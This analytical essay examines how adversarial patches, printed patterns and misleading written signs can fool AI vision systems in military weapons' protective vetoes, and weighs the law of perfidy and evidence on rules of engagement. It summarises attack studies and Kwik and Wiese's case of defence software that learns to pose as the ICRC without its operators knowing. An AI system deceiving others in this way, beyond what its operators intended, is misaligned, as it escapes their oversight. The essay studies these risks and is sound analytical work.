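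Outside a laboratory, an opponent can rarely edit the camera's image and has to change the scene instead, usually with a printed pattern. The pattern can be as conspicuous as the opponent likes, but it has to work from different angles and distances and in different light, even though the printer and the camera both alter its colours.

The two veto designs described earlier are vulnerable to different patterns. A pattern can protect an enemy truck from the ethical governor just by making the software less certain about it, as camouflage netting can. Lower certainty doesn't help against MinAI, because a person has already chosen the target, so an opponent has to make MinAI report something on its protected list. Most published experiments hide an object or lower a detector's confidence in it, so they are better evidence about the governor than about MinAI.

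### From a printed turtle to commercial cars

In the best-known experiment, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed a turtle with a patterned shell, and Google's image classifier labelled it a rifle even when they rotated it. At about the same time, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put markings that resembled ordinary wear on a stop sign, and a classifier labelled every image of it a 45 mph speed-limit sign.

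Another team soon disputed what the stop-sign result meant. Eykholt's team had tested a classifier, which labels an image already cropped around one object, and had cropped the sign by hand. A detector has to find the objects in a whole scene before it labels them. When the critics ran standard detectors on the same signs, the detectors identified them as stop signs every time. Galliott and Scholz agreed with the critics in 2018 and found it difficult to imagine a pattern that would fool a detector at every angle, range and light level.

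That is probably still right about a universal pattern, but researchers later used physical objects to fool detectors, including Faster R-CNN, the same algorithm that picked out the red crosses in the Australian demonstration. In 2019, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported altered signs that consistently deceived a commercial car's recognition system on the road.

The largest test on commercial products had less alarming results. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried published methods of hiding stop signs and speed-limit signs on four popular car models. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the patterns against public models. The effect did not carry over to the cars in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and method. The overall success rate was under 7%, compared with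 an average of almost 52% in the original papers. Yet one function of one car failed every time, so an average is a poor guide to the particular system an army owns.

The rate is low partly because once one of these cars detects a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until it has driven past. This is directly relevant to vetoes, because a pattern that hides a sign has to work at every moment when the car might detect it, while a pattern that makes a sign appear has to work only once. Wang and colleagues tested only hiding on the commercial cars, but they proved that with such a memory, hiding can never be easier than faking, and calculated that the difference can be very large.

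Suppose a weapon looks at a target ten times and aborts if it detects a protective emblem even once. Suppose also that a pattern designed to hide a real emblem or fake one has a 20% chance of working at each look, independently of the other looks. The chance of hiding a real emblem in all ten looks is about one in ten million, while the chance of faking one at least once is 89%. The weapon therefore protects real hospitals very well but is easy to trigger falsely. Requiring three detections would cut the chance of a successful fake to 32%, but the weapon would then ignore a real emblem that came into view only twice. In practice, a pattern that works in one video frame will probably work in the next, so the extra looks would change these chances less than the example suggests.

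### Patterns on real vehicles and people

Targets seen from the air are smaller and at more awkward angles than road signs, which are close to the camera and face it squarely. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) printed patches more than a metre long, laid them on or around three real cars, and filmed the cars from about 40 and 60 metres up. The detector's confidence scores for the vehicles fell to between 20% and 75% of their normal level. Patches around the cars had worked best in computer tests, but patches on the roof, where small placement errors mattered less, generally did better outdoors.

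Woo and Lee's tests strongly favored the attacker. They used knowledge of the detector's inner workings to design the patches against it, and the detector, YOLOv3, is old. An opponent facing a military seeker would seldom know as much about it unless someone had captured one.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) found a much weaker effect in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. They restricted their patterns to colours that a particular printer could reproduce, stuck the printed patterns on two die-cast model vehicles, and photographed them at a scale matching a drone's view. None of 21 attempts within the intended range of altitudes succeeded. With so few attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 13%, so the result does not rule out the 12% they found in simulation. They warn against treating the result as evidence about full-size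 vehicles outdoors.

In their simulations with a camera looking almost straight down, the patterns' success rate fell from 69% at altitudes of 19–30 metres to under 4% at 50–63 metres, because fine detail blurs with height. They also compared each pattern with an ordinary decal of the same size. For the detectors, the ordinary decal accounted for between half and nine-tenths of the apparent success. Without such a comparison, researchers may attribute to the pattern an effect that comes largely from covering part of the roof.

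Other recent results are more impressive but come from easier conditions. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports success rates of 66–73% for camouflage on a 1:18 scale vehicle. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), patches hid their wearers from detectors most effectively from 1 to 1.5 metres away, much closer than a drone would normally be.

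Words may be a more serious weakness than patterns. Some newer systems combine vision with a language model and can read text in a scene. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) misled such systems with written signs in up to 95.5% of attempts on a simulated aerial-tracking task. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) describes a benchmark in which misleading text reduced the accuracy of 99 such models by 26% on average. Such text comes closer to a false trigger than a pattern does, because it supplies a false identity. But people can read it too, so it is more like a painted emblem than an invisible pattern.

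None of these experiments made a detector report a protective emblem that wasn't there. An opponent has little need to do so, because an emblem in red paint works on every camera that sees in colour. An adversarial pattern offers an advantage mainly where paint would reveal the deception. Galliott and Scholz raise the possibility of one that could make a seeker report a red cross that nobody on the ground can see. Jonathan Kwik, in the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), imagines patterned sunglasses that make an autonomous tank classify soldiers as Red Cross staff, and a pattern that makes a surveillance system report dozens of civilians around an empty depot. Both are plausible extensions of the research, but the measurements from real vehicles suggest that they would be unreliable against an unfamiliar system at long range.

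### What people can catch

Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022) argue for human control as a fail-safe against errors like the one in their title, *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*. No person would make that mistake, so an operator who sees the image can correct it.

The argument for human review is convincing for adversarial patterns. If a seeker classifies a target as an ambulance and the screen shows a bare military truck, the operator has good reason to suspect a trick. Review helps much less with a painted cross or a soldier in a tracksuit, so it is more effective against the rarest and most technical fakes than against the cheap ones that armies already use.

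It also requires operators to trust what they see over the machine's label. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments for the Australian Army in which participants decided whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without AI labels on the screen. The labels made no significant difference in simple scenes where people felt confident of what they saw. That is mildly reassuring about false labels, although it also means that correct labels did not help. Operators might rely on the label much more when looking at a grainy image from a drone at dusk.

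Asking the software for its reasons is not a reliable safeguard, because the reasons can be manipulated too. Amoroso and colleagues describe an experiment in which the software still labelled a slightly altered photograph of a truck as "truck", but its explanation attributed the label entirely to the cloudy sky. If a learned model supplied the reasons for a veto listed on the governor's override screen, they would be open to the same kind of manipulation.

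### What a genuineness check does to real ambulances

To judge whether an emblem is genuine, a system needs evidence beyond the emblem, such as where the vehicle came from, who loaded it, whether it stops at hospitals, or whether it carries a valid digital credential. Any such check will accept some fakes and reject some genuine emblems, and the effect of these mistakes depends on how common fakes are.

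Return to the earlier example of 100 vehicles that display a red cross, 5 of them falsely. Suppose that a check more accurate than the surveillance considered there catches 90% of the false ones and wrongly rejects 5% of the genuine ones. These figures are illustrative, since no army has published real ones for such a check. It flags 4.5 false vehicles and 4.75 genuine ones on average. If a flag removed a vehicle's protection, about half of the vehicles that lost it would be real ambulances. The table shows what happens to the same check as abuse becomes more common:

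| False emblems per 100 vehicles | False vehicles flagged | Genuine vehicles flagged | Share of flagged vehicles that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 4.95 | 85% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 4.75 | 51% |
| 10 | 9 | 4.5 | 33% |
| 20 | 18 | 4 | 18% |
| 50 | 45 | 2.5 | 5% |

A commander who heard only that the check "catches 90% of fakes" could not tell which row applied. Most flags are false alarms where abuse is rare, but a flag is strong evidence where half the emblems are fake. Nobody knows the true rate of abuse in most wars, and it would change in response to the check, because opponents would fake more emblems if the check missed them and fewer if it worked.

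A real ambulance, though, has a 5% chance of being wrongly flagged in every row of the table, and the consequences for its crew get worse further down, because an attacker who has learned to trust the flags is more likely to act on one. Over ten independent checks, the chance of at least one wrongful flag rises to about 40%. If the errors are not independent, for instance because the check tends to flag faded paint or unusual routes, the same ambulances will be flagged repeatedly while others always get through.

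If 5 in 100 vehicles were fakes, the check could wrongly reject only about 0.5% of genuine vehicles while keeping them below a tenth of those flagged. To show with 95% confidence that it met that standard, testers would need to run it on about 600 genuine vehicles without a single error. Those would have to include village ambulances and cars with a hand-painted cross, which are the most likely to look fake. The 90% catch rate would hold only while opponents kept using the fakes that the developers had tested.

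### When civilians look like targets

Patterns can also make protected people seem like legitimate targets. Kwik's article opens with a fictional town where an occupying army's automatic sentry guns suddenly kill dozens of people coming home from market. All of them were carrying turtle figurines that the enemy had printed and handed out. The figurines' shells caused the guns' software to detect rifles. The army withdraws the guns amid the outrage, as the enemy had planned. In terms of the earlier model, the enemy gains a lot from each civilian death and no longer has to wait for the attacker to decide to fire.

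Kwik writes that this could happen today. The published turtle supports that claim less than it seems to, because it fooled an image classifier, not a sentry gun that had to find a small object in a moving person's hand. The scenario also requires a weapon that fires based on a single detection. Similar deception would not make a MinAI weapon start an attack, but it could make the weapon fail to abort one on a protected site. Galliott and Scholz mention that someone might cover a protective symbol with marks that look like weathering, so that people still recognise it but the software does not.

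Hiding civilians may be easier than disguising them as fighters. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a detector in a slow-moving car found a pedestrian with more than 90% confidence when the pedestrian held a blank sheet of paper, but missed the same pedestrian completely when the sheet carried a printed pattern. If the governor's software missed people this way, it would leave them out of its estimate of civilian harm and might approve a strike it should have blocked.

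Defences can cause the same error. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compared methods that find a suspicious patch in an image and remove it before the detector runs. Two of them worked well against a printed patch. A third, which had performed well on digital images, tended to mistake people for patches. In a weapon, a filter like that could remove civilians from the image and so stop the veto from protecting them, even without an enemy attack.

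A civilian can also look like a target without such a pattern. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine other civilians, seven of them children, after the military mistook the water jugs he had loaded into his car for explosives. Just Security suggests that software trained to spot car bombs may have contributed to this strike and to a similar one in Lebanon in 2023, but concedes that outsiders cannot know. People approved the Kabul strike, and an operator who makes the same mistake as the software cannot catch it.

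## Whether deceiving a machine counts as perfidy

In the Lieber Institute's scenario, a false medical convoy deceives two automated systems but no people, and human defenders die. If the convoy had deceived an officer in the same way, the attack would be a clear case of perfidy under Article 37 of Additional Protocol I. Lawyers disagree about whether deceiving only machines also counts.

*Scenario 15*, a worked example in a legal toolkit from NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE), divides perfidy into four conditions. The deception must concern a protection under the law of war and invite the adversary's confidence in that protection. The deceiver must intend to betray that confidence, and an adversary must be killed, injured or captured as a result. Each condition is harder to apply when the deception targets a machine.

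### A sign of legal protection

The convoy meets the first condition because humanitarian transponder codes have an agreed meaning. Another deception in CCDCOE's example does not meet it. One army hacks the system its enemy uses to track friendly forces and swaps the two sides' symbols. The enemy's pilots suspend their attack because they think they may be about to bomb their own troops, and many soldiers on their side die as a result. These deaths do not make the hack perfidy, because the law of war does not protect soldiers from their own side. Tricking a weapon's safeguard against friendly fire is therefore a lawful ruse as far as Article 37 is concerned.

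An adversarial input is harder to judge under the rule on perfidy, because it has no agreed meaning outside the classifier it deceives. White, Kwik and Velenczei would treat it like a false emblem if the opponent engineered it to make the classifier report protected status and then exploited the result.

Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, distinguishes a pattern meant to make the software output a protected label, such as "civilian", from one meant only to stop it from reporting a soldier. The second resembles camouflage, but it may also cause the software to output "civilian", and an opponent without access to the software may never find out. Two soldiers in identical patterned shirts could then be in different legal positions because one knew more about the classifier.

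Price, a US Marine Corps lawyer, adds that hiding inside a computer network is almost the same as posing as a civilian, since nearly all the surrounding code is civilian. This is a serious problem for applying the ban on perfidy to malware. It matters less for weapons that observe the physical world, where people can use ordinary camouflage without claiming protected status.

### Whose confidence counts

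Article 37 defines perfidy as "inviting the confidence of an adversary to lead him to believe" in a legal protection. Price argues that this wording requires a human victim. The article prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy, and nobody can kill or injure an object. Computers process information without believing it, and the commander remains responsible for deciding who is protected. The International Criminal Court's definition of the crime and the American rule for military commissions both refer to the confidence or belief of "one or more persons".

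Kwik reached the same conclusion in 2024, describing these thoughts as preliminary. On one reading, a weapon is an extension of its owner's will, so deceiving the weapon deceives the owner. Kwik preferred the other reading, in which "adversary" means a human and machines "cannot be fooled into anything" because they only execute their programming. Kwik accepted that perfidy would be easier to argue if a false label led a human operator to cancel a strike.

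That exception covers many cases, because the person deceived need not be the person who dies. Price takes an example from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations. A unit emails the enemy an offer to surrender, then ambushes the soldiers sent to accept it. This is perfidy even if none of those soldiers knew about the email. If an officer had read "medical convoy" on a screen and held fire, the human-only reading would likewise cover the deaths that followed. The dispute matters only when no person relied on the classification. Most proposals for human control have a person approve attacks, but for the human-only reading to cover deception of its weapons, an army would need a person to approve decisions not to attack.

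The experts behind the *Tallinn Manual* disagreed about whether deceiving only a machine can count as perfidy. In Price's version of the case they considered, an enemy sends malware to the pacemakers of senior defence officials. The pacemakers accept it as a manufacturer's update, then malfunction and kill some of the officials. Most of the experts considered this perfidy, while a minority held that the confidence betrayed must be a human's.

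Price sides with the minority but admits that the distinction can look arbitrary. The same malware causing the same death is perfidy if the patient has to tap "accept" on a phone, but not if the pacemaker installs updates automatically. Price replies that the ban on perfidy protects trust between people, and that an official who is a lawful target has no general right to be spared.

### The functional reading

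White and colleagues look instead at what the deceived system did. If it classified an object as protected and therefore withheld an otherwise lawful attack, they say it relied on the sign in the sense that matters for perfidy. The ban on perfidy exists to keep signs of protection reliable, so that armies can respect them without being attacked for doing so. A false sign damages that reliability whether a soldier or a classifier reads it. They also think a gap in the law would worsen the compliance paradox.

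Price's objections fit pacemakers better than protective vetoes. A pacemaker checks whether an update is authentic, regardless of protected status, while a veto looks for protected status and blocks the attack if it finds it. Price also compares deceiving a computer to using an enemy's passwords. The law allows the use of enemy passwords because armies are expected to guard them, but it forbids fighting in the enemy's uniform because uniforms cannot work if they are secret or constantly changing. The same is true of a red cross, so by Price's comparison the signs that trigger a veto are more like uniforms than passwords.

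The functional reading still has a problem with the wording, because it is a stretch to say that a convoy led a classifier "to believe" something. Even if states accepted that reading of Article 37, a prosecutor at the International Criminal Court would have to show that the accused deceived "one or more persons", a phrase the Lieber Institute article does not discuss. A state could then be responsible for perfidy even though the court could not convict anyone of it.

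The Hague Regulations of 1907, which still apply alongside the Protocol, might avoid this difficulty because they forbid killing or wounding the enemy "treacherously". Price concedes that the word is broad enough to include deceiving a computer, but considers it too vague to settle the matter. According to *Law-of-War Perfidy*, twentieth-century treaties turned a popular idea of betrayal into a technical term. The functional reading is closer to that older idea, while Price's is closer to the treaty text.

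### What Kwik and Velenczei changed

Two of the three people who proposed the functional reading in June 2026 had recently leaned toward the human-only reading. Kwik preferred the human-only reading in 2024. In another Lieber Institute article, written with Adriaan Wiese in December 2025, Kwik attributed that reading to "some" without endorsing it, and by June 2026 Kwik was arguing against it.

In *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems* (August 2025), Velenczei concluded that an autonomous system's capacity to be deceived under Article 37 was "highly limited, if not impossible" under current understandings. In one of Velenczei's cases, a weapon is programmed to hold fire for a white flag, and an enemy exploits this to attack personnel. Velenczei doubted that the weapon could form the necessary belief, but called for a re-examination of the law's protective purposes.

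The treaty did not change in the meantime, and the 2026 article cites no new court ruling or state practice on deceived machines. It gives more weight to the purpose of the ban and less to the ordinary meaning of "believe". It also starts from the false convoy, which uses the trick to kill, whereas Kwik's 2024 discussion was mainly about soldiers who trick a weapon into sparing them. The later article cites that discussion for the gap that a human-only reading would leave, but does not mention that Kwik preferred that reading. This quick change of mind among specialists probably means that existing law does not clearly answer the question.

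### Intent to betray

Under both readings, the relevant intent is human. White and colleagues limit their definition to deception that a system's designers or operators intend, excluding unforeseen tactics that the software discovers. Boothby (2025) notes in *AI Warfare and the Law* that machines bear no criminal responsibility and that a commander who is unaware of a crime lacks the required intent and knowledge.

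This lets a government argue in its defence that its convoy learned to broadcast medical codes by accident. Investigators might find out from a captured vehicle what it broadcast, but they would probably need the design records to learn why. The excuse would be less believable the second time, because a commander who has read a report on the first incident and deploys the same software again knows what it may do. White and colleagues leave open whether such recklessness should be enough.

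### Death, injury or capture

If the false convoy had destroyed only uncrewed launchers, neither reading would make the attack unlawful perfidy, because the ban does not cover damage to property. As armies replace crews with machines, more deceptions will fall outside the ban for this reason. The United States also rejects the view that the customary ban covers capture. It is also unclear whether the ban covers failed attempts. Price reports that the text of Article 37 does not mention them, that the ICRC's commentary includes them, and that the *Tallinn Manual* experts could not agree.

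Like a fighter who wears civilian clothes only to avoid a drone, an opponent who uses deception only to avert an attack is unlikely to violate Article 37. A soldier whose shirt makes a drone misidentify them as a civilian, and who then walks home, may meet the definition of perfidy without breaking the prohibition. Kwik calls this "simple perfidy".

The functional reading therefore solves only part of the compliance paradox. White and colleagues also require harm to a person, so an army that used false signs only to protect its depots could exploit a veto repeatedly without committing unlawful perfidy under their definition.

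### Civilians who are not there

Kwik also considers a weapon that cancels its attack when it detects too many civilians near the target. An opponent uses an adversarial input to make it detect dozens of people on the empty roof of a military compound. Kwik's first instinct is that this is not human shielding, because that ban is meant to keep civilians out of danger and nobody is in danger here. Kwik compares this to an army spreading a false rumour that civilians live in the empty rooms beside an arms depot. Kwik accepts that others could reasonably disagree.

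The treaty's wording supports Kwik's instinct, since Article 51(7) forbids using "the presence or movements" of civilians and a fake crowd contains none. If Kwik is right, faking a crowd will often be lawful, even though assembling a real one to protect the compound is a war crime. Opponents would then have a legal reason to fake civilians instead of endangering real ones. That is better for civilians at first, but may be worse for them later if an attacker that has been tricked by fake crowds stops trusting its software when it detects a real one.

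### Software that learns to pose as the Red Cross

The ban on misusing protective emblems has none of these conditions. In a December 2025 article for the Lieber Institute, Kwik and Wiese test how far the ban reaches, using their example of network-defence software that learns to pose as the ICRC.

The operators set only a goal, such as minimising successful cyberattacks. The software can set up decoys, which are fake systems that mislead intruders. If decoys that look like the ICRC's systems reduce attacks, training will favour them, and the operators may not know the software is using them.

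Kwik and Wiese's initial assessment is that the disguise breaches Article 38 even if the operators are unaware of it and it deceives only the enemy's attack software. The emblem rule would therefore cover a case that White and colleagues deliberately leave out of their definition of perfidy. The breach would not necessarily make anyone a criminal, because the operators neither intended the misuse nor knew about it.

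Whether the deception is lawful depends on what the software poses as. Kwik and Wiese think it is probably lawful for the software to pose as an ordinary civilian network for purely defensive purposes, and they compare this to camouflage. Lawyers disagree about posing as part of the enemy's own network, because some think the ban on using enemy insignia applies only during an attack.

It is also unclear what counts as an emblem on a network. A fake website that displays a red cross is a fairly easy case, but an internet address or a pattern of traffic is harder to classify. The words "Red Cross" have explicit protection under the First Geneva Convention, yet according to Price, the *Tallinn Manual* experts could not agree on whether sending an email from a false "@icrc.org" address breaks the rule. Kwik and Wiese suggest training the software further to treat certain signs, domains and addresses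 as off limits, though they warn that combining this with its other training is technically difficult.

The table applies the competing readings to six cases. Its entries are inferences from these arguments, since no court appears to have ruled on any of the cases.

| Case | Perfidy, human-only reading | Perfidy, functional reading | Emblem rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The false medical convoy kills defenders, and no person relied on the classification | Not prohibited | Prohibited | Broken if the codes count as a recognised signal |
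| The same convoy, but an officer read the classification and held fire | Prohibited | Prohibited | Broken if the codes count as a recognised signal |
| The same convoy destroys only uncrewed launchers | Not prohibited | Not prohibited | Broken if the codes count as a recognised signal |
| A patterned shirt makes a drone report a civilian, and the soldier escapes | Not prohibited | Not prohibited | Does not apply |
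| A sticker that only a machine reads as a red cross saves an ammunition truck | Not prohibited | Not prohibited | Unclear |
| A painted red cross saves the same truck | Not prohibited | Not prohibited | Broken |

### What would settle the question

States could settle this question through practice if enough of them treated deceiving machines as unlawful because they believed the law required it. Price wrote in 2020 that states had used cyber capabilities in armed conflict too rarely to form such norms. Such practice is also hard to observe, because an army that can deceive enemy classifiers has good reason to keep its method secret.

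States could clarify the question more quickly through their military manuals. A defence ministry could state in one sentence whether it thinks Article 37 covers deceiving a machine, and other governments could respond. That statement would carry more weight than the majority view in the *Tallinn Manual*, which does not represent the official position of any state.

Article 36 of the Protocol requires its parties to review new weapons, so their lawyers would have to decide whether deceiving a machine counts as perfidy before anyone used a drone built to broadcast medical codes. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, examines whether the duty to review weapons is also customary law, which matters for countries outside the Protocol. But governments rarely publish their reviews, so one country's answer might not influence the others.

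A court ruling would probably carry the most authority, but it may be a long way off. It would require a death, a defendant, and proof of what the designers intended. At the International Criminal Court, the judges would also have to decide how the words "one or more persons" apply to deceiving a machine, unless the member states amended them first.

Price would leave the rule on perfidy unchanged and extend the emblem rule to images intended to look like an emblem to a machine. This seems the better reform for protective vetoes. It avoids the question of what a machine believes and, unlike either reading of perfidy, would cover a sticker that only protects an ammunition truck from attack. It would not help with fighters disguised as civilians, because civilians have no emblem to misuse.

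### How far a ban would deter

A wider ban on perfidy would add little deterrence against an opponent who already paints red crosses on ammunition trucks, because that opponent is already breaking the law. The fake in the earlier example protects a target worth 10 half the time and carries a 5% chance of punishment. If the penalty for misusing the emblem is 40, the expected gain is 3, ignoring the cost of the paint. If a charge of perfidy raised the penalty to 60, the gain would fall only to 2.

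The ban would probably have more effect on armies that employ legal advisers and have not yet decided what to build. A fighter can paint a false protective sign without anyone's permission. Building a fleet of drones that imitates medical convoys takes engineers, tests and a budget, so more people have a chance to object, and their records could later help to prove intent. Price doubts that states would obey a rule against hiding malware among civilian code, but a ban limited to recognised signs of protection would restrict them much less.

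## What happens when constraints are loosened or tightened

Armies have changed their own rules while lawyers still disagree about perfidy. The NATO-led force in Afghanistan tightened its rules in 2009, and Israel, Ukraine and the United States have loosened theirs since October 2023. These changes mostly governed human decisions, so they are only indirect evidence about vetoes coded into weapons, but they are the best available evidence on whether loosening reduces exploitation and how many civilians it kills.

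### Afghanistan, where the rules tightened

When General Stanley McChrystal took command of the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF) in Afghanistan in mid-2009, its troops already had to follow the rules of distinction and proportionality. On 2 July he issued a directive that went further by requiring leaders at every level to limit air strikes on homes and other places where civilians were likely to die, even though this put their own troops at more risk.

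Felter and Shapiro (2017) explain in *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy* that McChrystal believed ISAF would lose the war if it lost the Afghan public's support. He wrote that "We will not win based on the number of Taliban killed". His policy became known as courageous restraint. The Taliban's habit of fighting close to civilians was part of the problem, and McChrystal responded to it with more restraint.

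ISAF killed and wounded fewer civilians after the directive. Over the following year, casualties attributed to American, NATO and Afghan forces fell by 28%, and deaths from air attacks fell by more than a third. Allowing for the amount of fighting, Felter and Shapiro found that ISAF caused about 0.04 civilian casualties per combat incident before the change and about 0.02 after it. The fall began in late May, several weeks before the directive, so the written rule cannot explain all of it. Commanders were apparently already urging soldiers to take more care. A larger share of small incidents would also have lowered the rate, even if soldiers had taken no extra care.

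Total civilian deaths nevertheless rose to 2,412 in 2009, the most in any year of the war up to then, according to UN figures reported by the Associated Press in February 2010. Insurgents caused most of them. Felter and Shapiro concede that the limits on firepower protected the Taliban as well as civilians, and they think this probably contributed to the increase.

By the paper's own figures, restraint would have had to increase the number of combat incidents by about 12% to cancel out its benefit for civilians. Insurgents caused about 0.15 civilian casualties per incident throughout the period, so the two sides together caused about 0.19 before the rules changed and 0.17 after. Fighting did increase that summer, but it declined again in the autumn and winter under the same rules, so the season probably explains much of the rise.

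### Later attacks and lost tips

Felter and Shapiro's case for restraint also rests on the backlash against coalition forces in Iraq. They report that the median incident in which coalition forces caused civilian casualties led to about two extra insurgent attacks in the average district over the next two weeks. Coalition tip lines in the surrounding province received about 1.6 fewer tips in the week after such an incident. In *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing*, Shaver and Shapiro (2016) used newly declassified records of these tips and found that tips increased after insurgents killed civilians.

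On these figures, a strike that also harms civilians has to prevent about two attacks in the district within a fortnight to avoid a net increase. Destroying a bomb workshop might prevent that many, but killing one guard at a depot probably would not.

In Afghanistan, an ISAF advisory team found in April 2010 that attacks on the coalition increased after coalition forces killed civilians and stayed higher for 14 weeks. Felter, who had led the team, gave the duration as three weeks in a 2017 interview, Carnegie Council's *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy*. Neither account includes the number of extra attacks, so the size of the effect is less certain for Afghanistan than for Iraq. The team's work included explaining McChrystal's policy to the troops, so Felter was not a neutral judge of that policy.

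Attacks on the coalition increased even when the Taliban had caused the casualties, though by less than when the coalition had caused them. Felter attributes this to many Afghans blaming the Americans for being there at all. An armed group in that position has little to fear from civilian deaths, whoever causes them. In the model of shielding, that makes b, the opponent's gain from each civilian killed, more likely to be positive.

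One episode suggests that restraint can also deny an opponent this gain. In January 2010 the Taliban spread a false rumour in Garmsir, Helmand province, that American troops had defaced a Koran. An angry crowd threw rocks and bricks at a unit of Marines, seriously injuring several. The rules of engagement allowed the Marines to use force, but they held their fire, and the crowd dispersed when it learned the rumour was false. In the following months the battalion was among the most successful in the country at finding roadside bombs, largely because of tips from local people. One battalion is weak evidence, since a disciplined unit may have been better at finding bombs anyway. But if the rumour was meant to provoke a shooting, looser rules would have made it more likely to work.

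Felter limits the argument to wars in which the population's help decides the outcome. He says civilian deaths on the road to Baghdad in 2003 would have been just as tragic but would not have stopped the army from overthrowing Saddam Hussein. In a war between regular armies, the case for restraint therefore depends much more on law and morality than on tips from civilians.

### What the soldiers said

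Many troops who had to apply the Afghan rules thought the Taliban were exploiting them. "They're using our rules of engagement against us," a Marine told the Associated Press in February 2010, during the offensive to take the town of Marjah. If a man walked out of a building that insurgents had been shooting from, the Marines could not fire at him unless he was carrying a weapon or they had seen him drop one. The Marine said his platoon had repeatedly seen men drop their guns into ditches and blend in with civilians. It was unclear how often this happened.

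Air support was slow too. In one case, troops under heavy fire asked for help and waited 90 minutes for helicopters to fire, because it took that long to identify who was shooting. A fighter who could get away within an hour was as safe as if the helicopters had been forbidden to fire. In Fallujah in November 2004, by contrast, Marines had routinely called in air strikes on buildings with snipers inside.

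Some units had to withdraw or hold their fire. A Ranger officer told Felter and Shapiro about a platoon that took fire from a thick-walled compound and had a man seriously wounded. Headquarters refused the platoon's request for a Hellfire missile from a helicopter and told it to withdraw. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Risk, Military Ethics and Irregular Warfare* describes Marines who watched a group apparently planting roadside bombs but could not attack because civilians lived nearby. Any bomb the Marines left in the road could later kill civilians as well as soldiers.

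These accounts are good evidence that the rules helped some Taliban fighters survive, but weaker evidence that the rules made exploitation more common. The Associated Press also reported that fighters in Marjah were increasingly using civilians as shields to exploit the rules, and that troops could see women and children on rooftops and in windows. But the battle was only five days old, so "increasingly" describes a change within those days, not between the months before and after July 2009.

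The motive is also uncertain. Brigadier General Mohiudin Ghori, who commanded the Afghan troops, said, "They are trying to get us to fire on them and kill the civilians." Shah (2010), in *Afghanistan war*, adds that the Taliban were adept at using civilian deaths as propaganda. If Ghori was right, looser rules would have given the Taliban what they wanted. The men who dropped their guns, by contrast, wanted the Marines not to fire.

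The details of the rules were secret, but American troops believed the Taliban knew them well. Insurgents could work out much of a rule by watching when soldiers fired. An opponent could presumably learn a weapon's secret threshold the same way.

In July 2010 McChrystal's successor, David Petraeus, revised the directive. The new version made protecting troops and protecting civilians equal moral imperatives and barred subordinate commanders from adding their own restrictions. Petraeus was responding to complaints from soldiers, some of which had reached Congress. Comparing Taliban behaviour before and after the revision would be a useful test of whether loosening constraints deters exploitation, but Felter and Shapiro do not do this.

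### Ukraine's drone training

Ukraine is the closest example of an army loosening its rules because the enemy was exploiting them. In May 2025, David Kirichenko reported in AI Frontiers that Ukraine had updated its drone training to treat relatively ambiguous targets as threats. He does not describe the earlier rule, but the word "updated" implies that operators had needed clearer signs of a military target.

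Kirichenko presents the change as a response to Russian violations of the law of war, which he says included disguise and human shields. But the soldier he quotes in support, from the 13th National Guard Brigade, talks about reciprocity, which is a different aim from making Russian soldiers stop wearing civilian clothes. If the Russians use methods that violate the norms of warfare, the soldier says, "we must respond accordingly". Military need also mattered. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, says Ukraine has no regulation limiting military AI because it currently needs something "very efficient that can kill Russians".

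Kirichenko warns that the new training makes automated drones more likely to attack civilians, wounded soldiers and even Ukrainian troops. He gives no figures for any of these groups, so the number of additional deaths is unknown.

Ukrainian reports of disguise continued until at least April 2026, though it is unclear from them whether the tactic would have been even more common under the old training. The reports suggest that Ukrainian forces still hesitate to shoot, since an officer in Pokrovsk said that they could not fire on civilians.

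One reason for this hesitation is that the people a Ukrainian drone might mistake for disguised Russians are mostly Ukrainians, including residents who could report where the Russians are. An army defending its own towns harms its own side when it makes such mistakes, so it is hard for it to promise that it will always fire.

A looser rule also makes it easier for an opponent to draw fire on purpose. Kirichenko expects that as automated systems pick and attack targets faster, armies will face more pressure to send wounded soldiers forward as decoys, to trigger strikes and expose the enemy's positions. A veto that recognised people who were out of the fight would protect against this tactic, while training a system to treat anyone it is unsure about as a threat makes the tactic more likely to work.

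### Israel's limits after October 2023

Israel had shifted some risk from its soldiers to civilians before 2023. In a 2005 article, the philosopher Asa Kasher and Major General Amos Yadlin argued that a state owes more protection to its own soldiers than to enemy civilians outside its control. The Foreign Policy Research Institute essay describes their view as influential in the 2009 fighting in Gaza, in which more than 1,300 Gazans reportedly died. According to press reports, commanders told soldiers to protect themselves first and civilians second.

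The philosophers Michael Walzer and Avishai Margalit objected to Kasher and Yadlin's argument with an imaginary case in which Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, captures a kibbutz and soldiers accept extra risk to save the Israeli hostages there. Walzer and Margalit argue that soldiers owe the same care to Lebanese villagers whom Hezbollah has brought in as shields, because the villagers threaten nobody either. Even if Kasher and Yadlin are right about soldiers, their argument is much weaker when a drone can hold its fire without endangering anyone on its own side.

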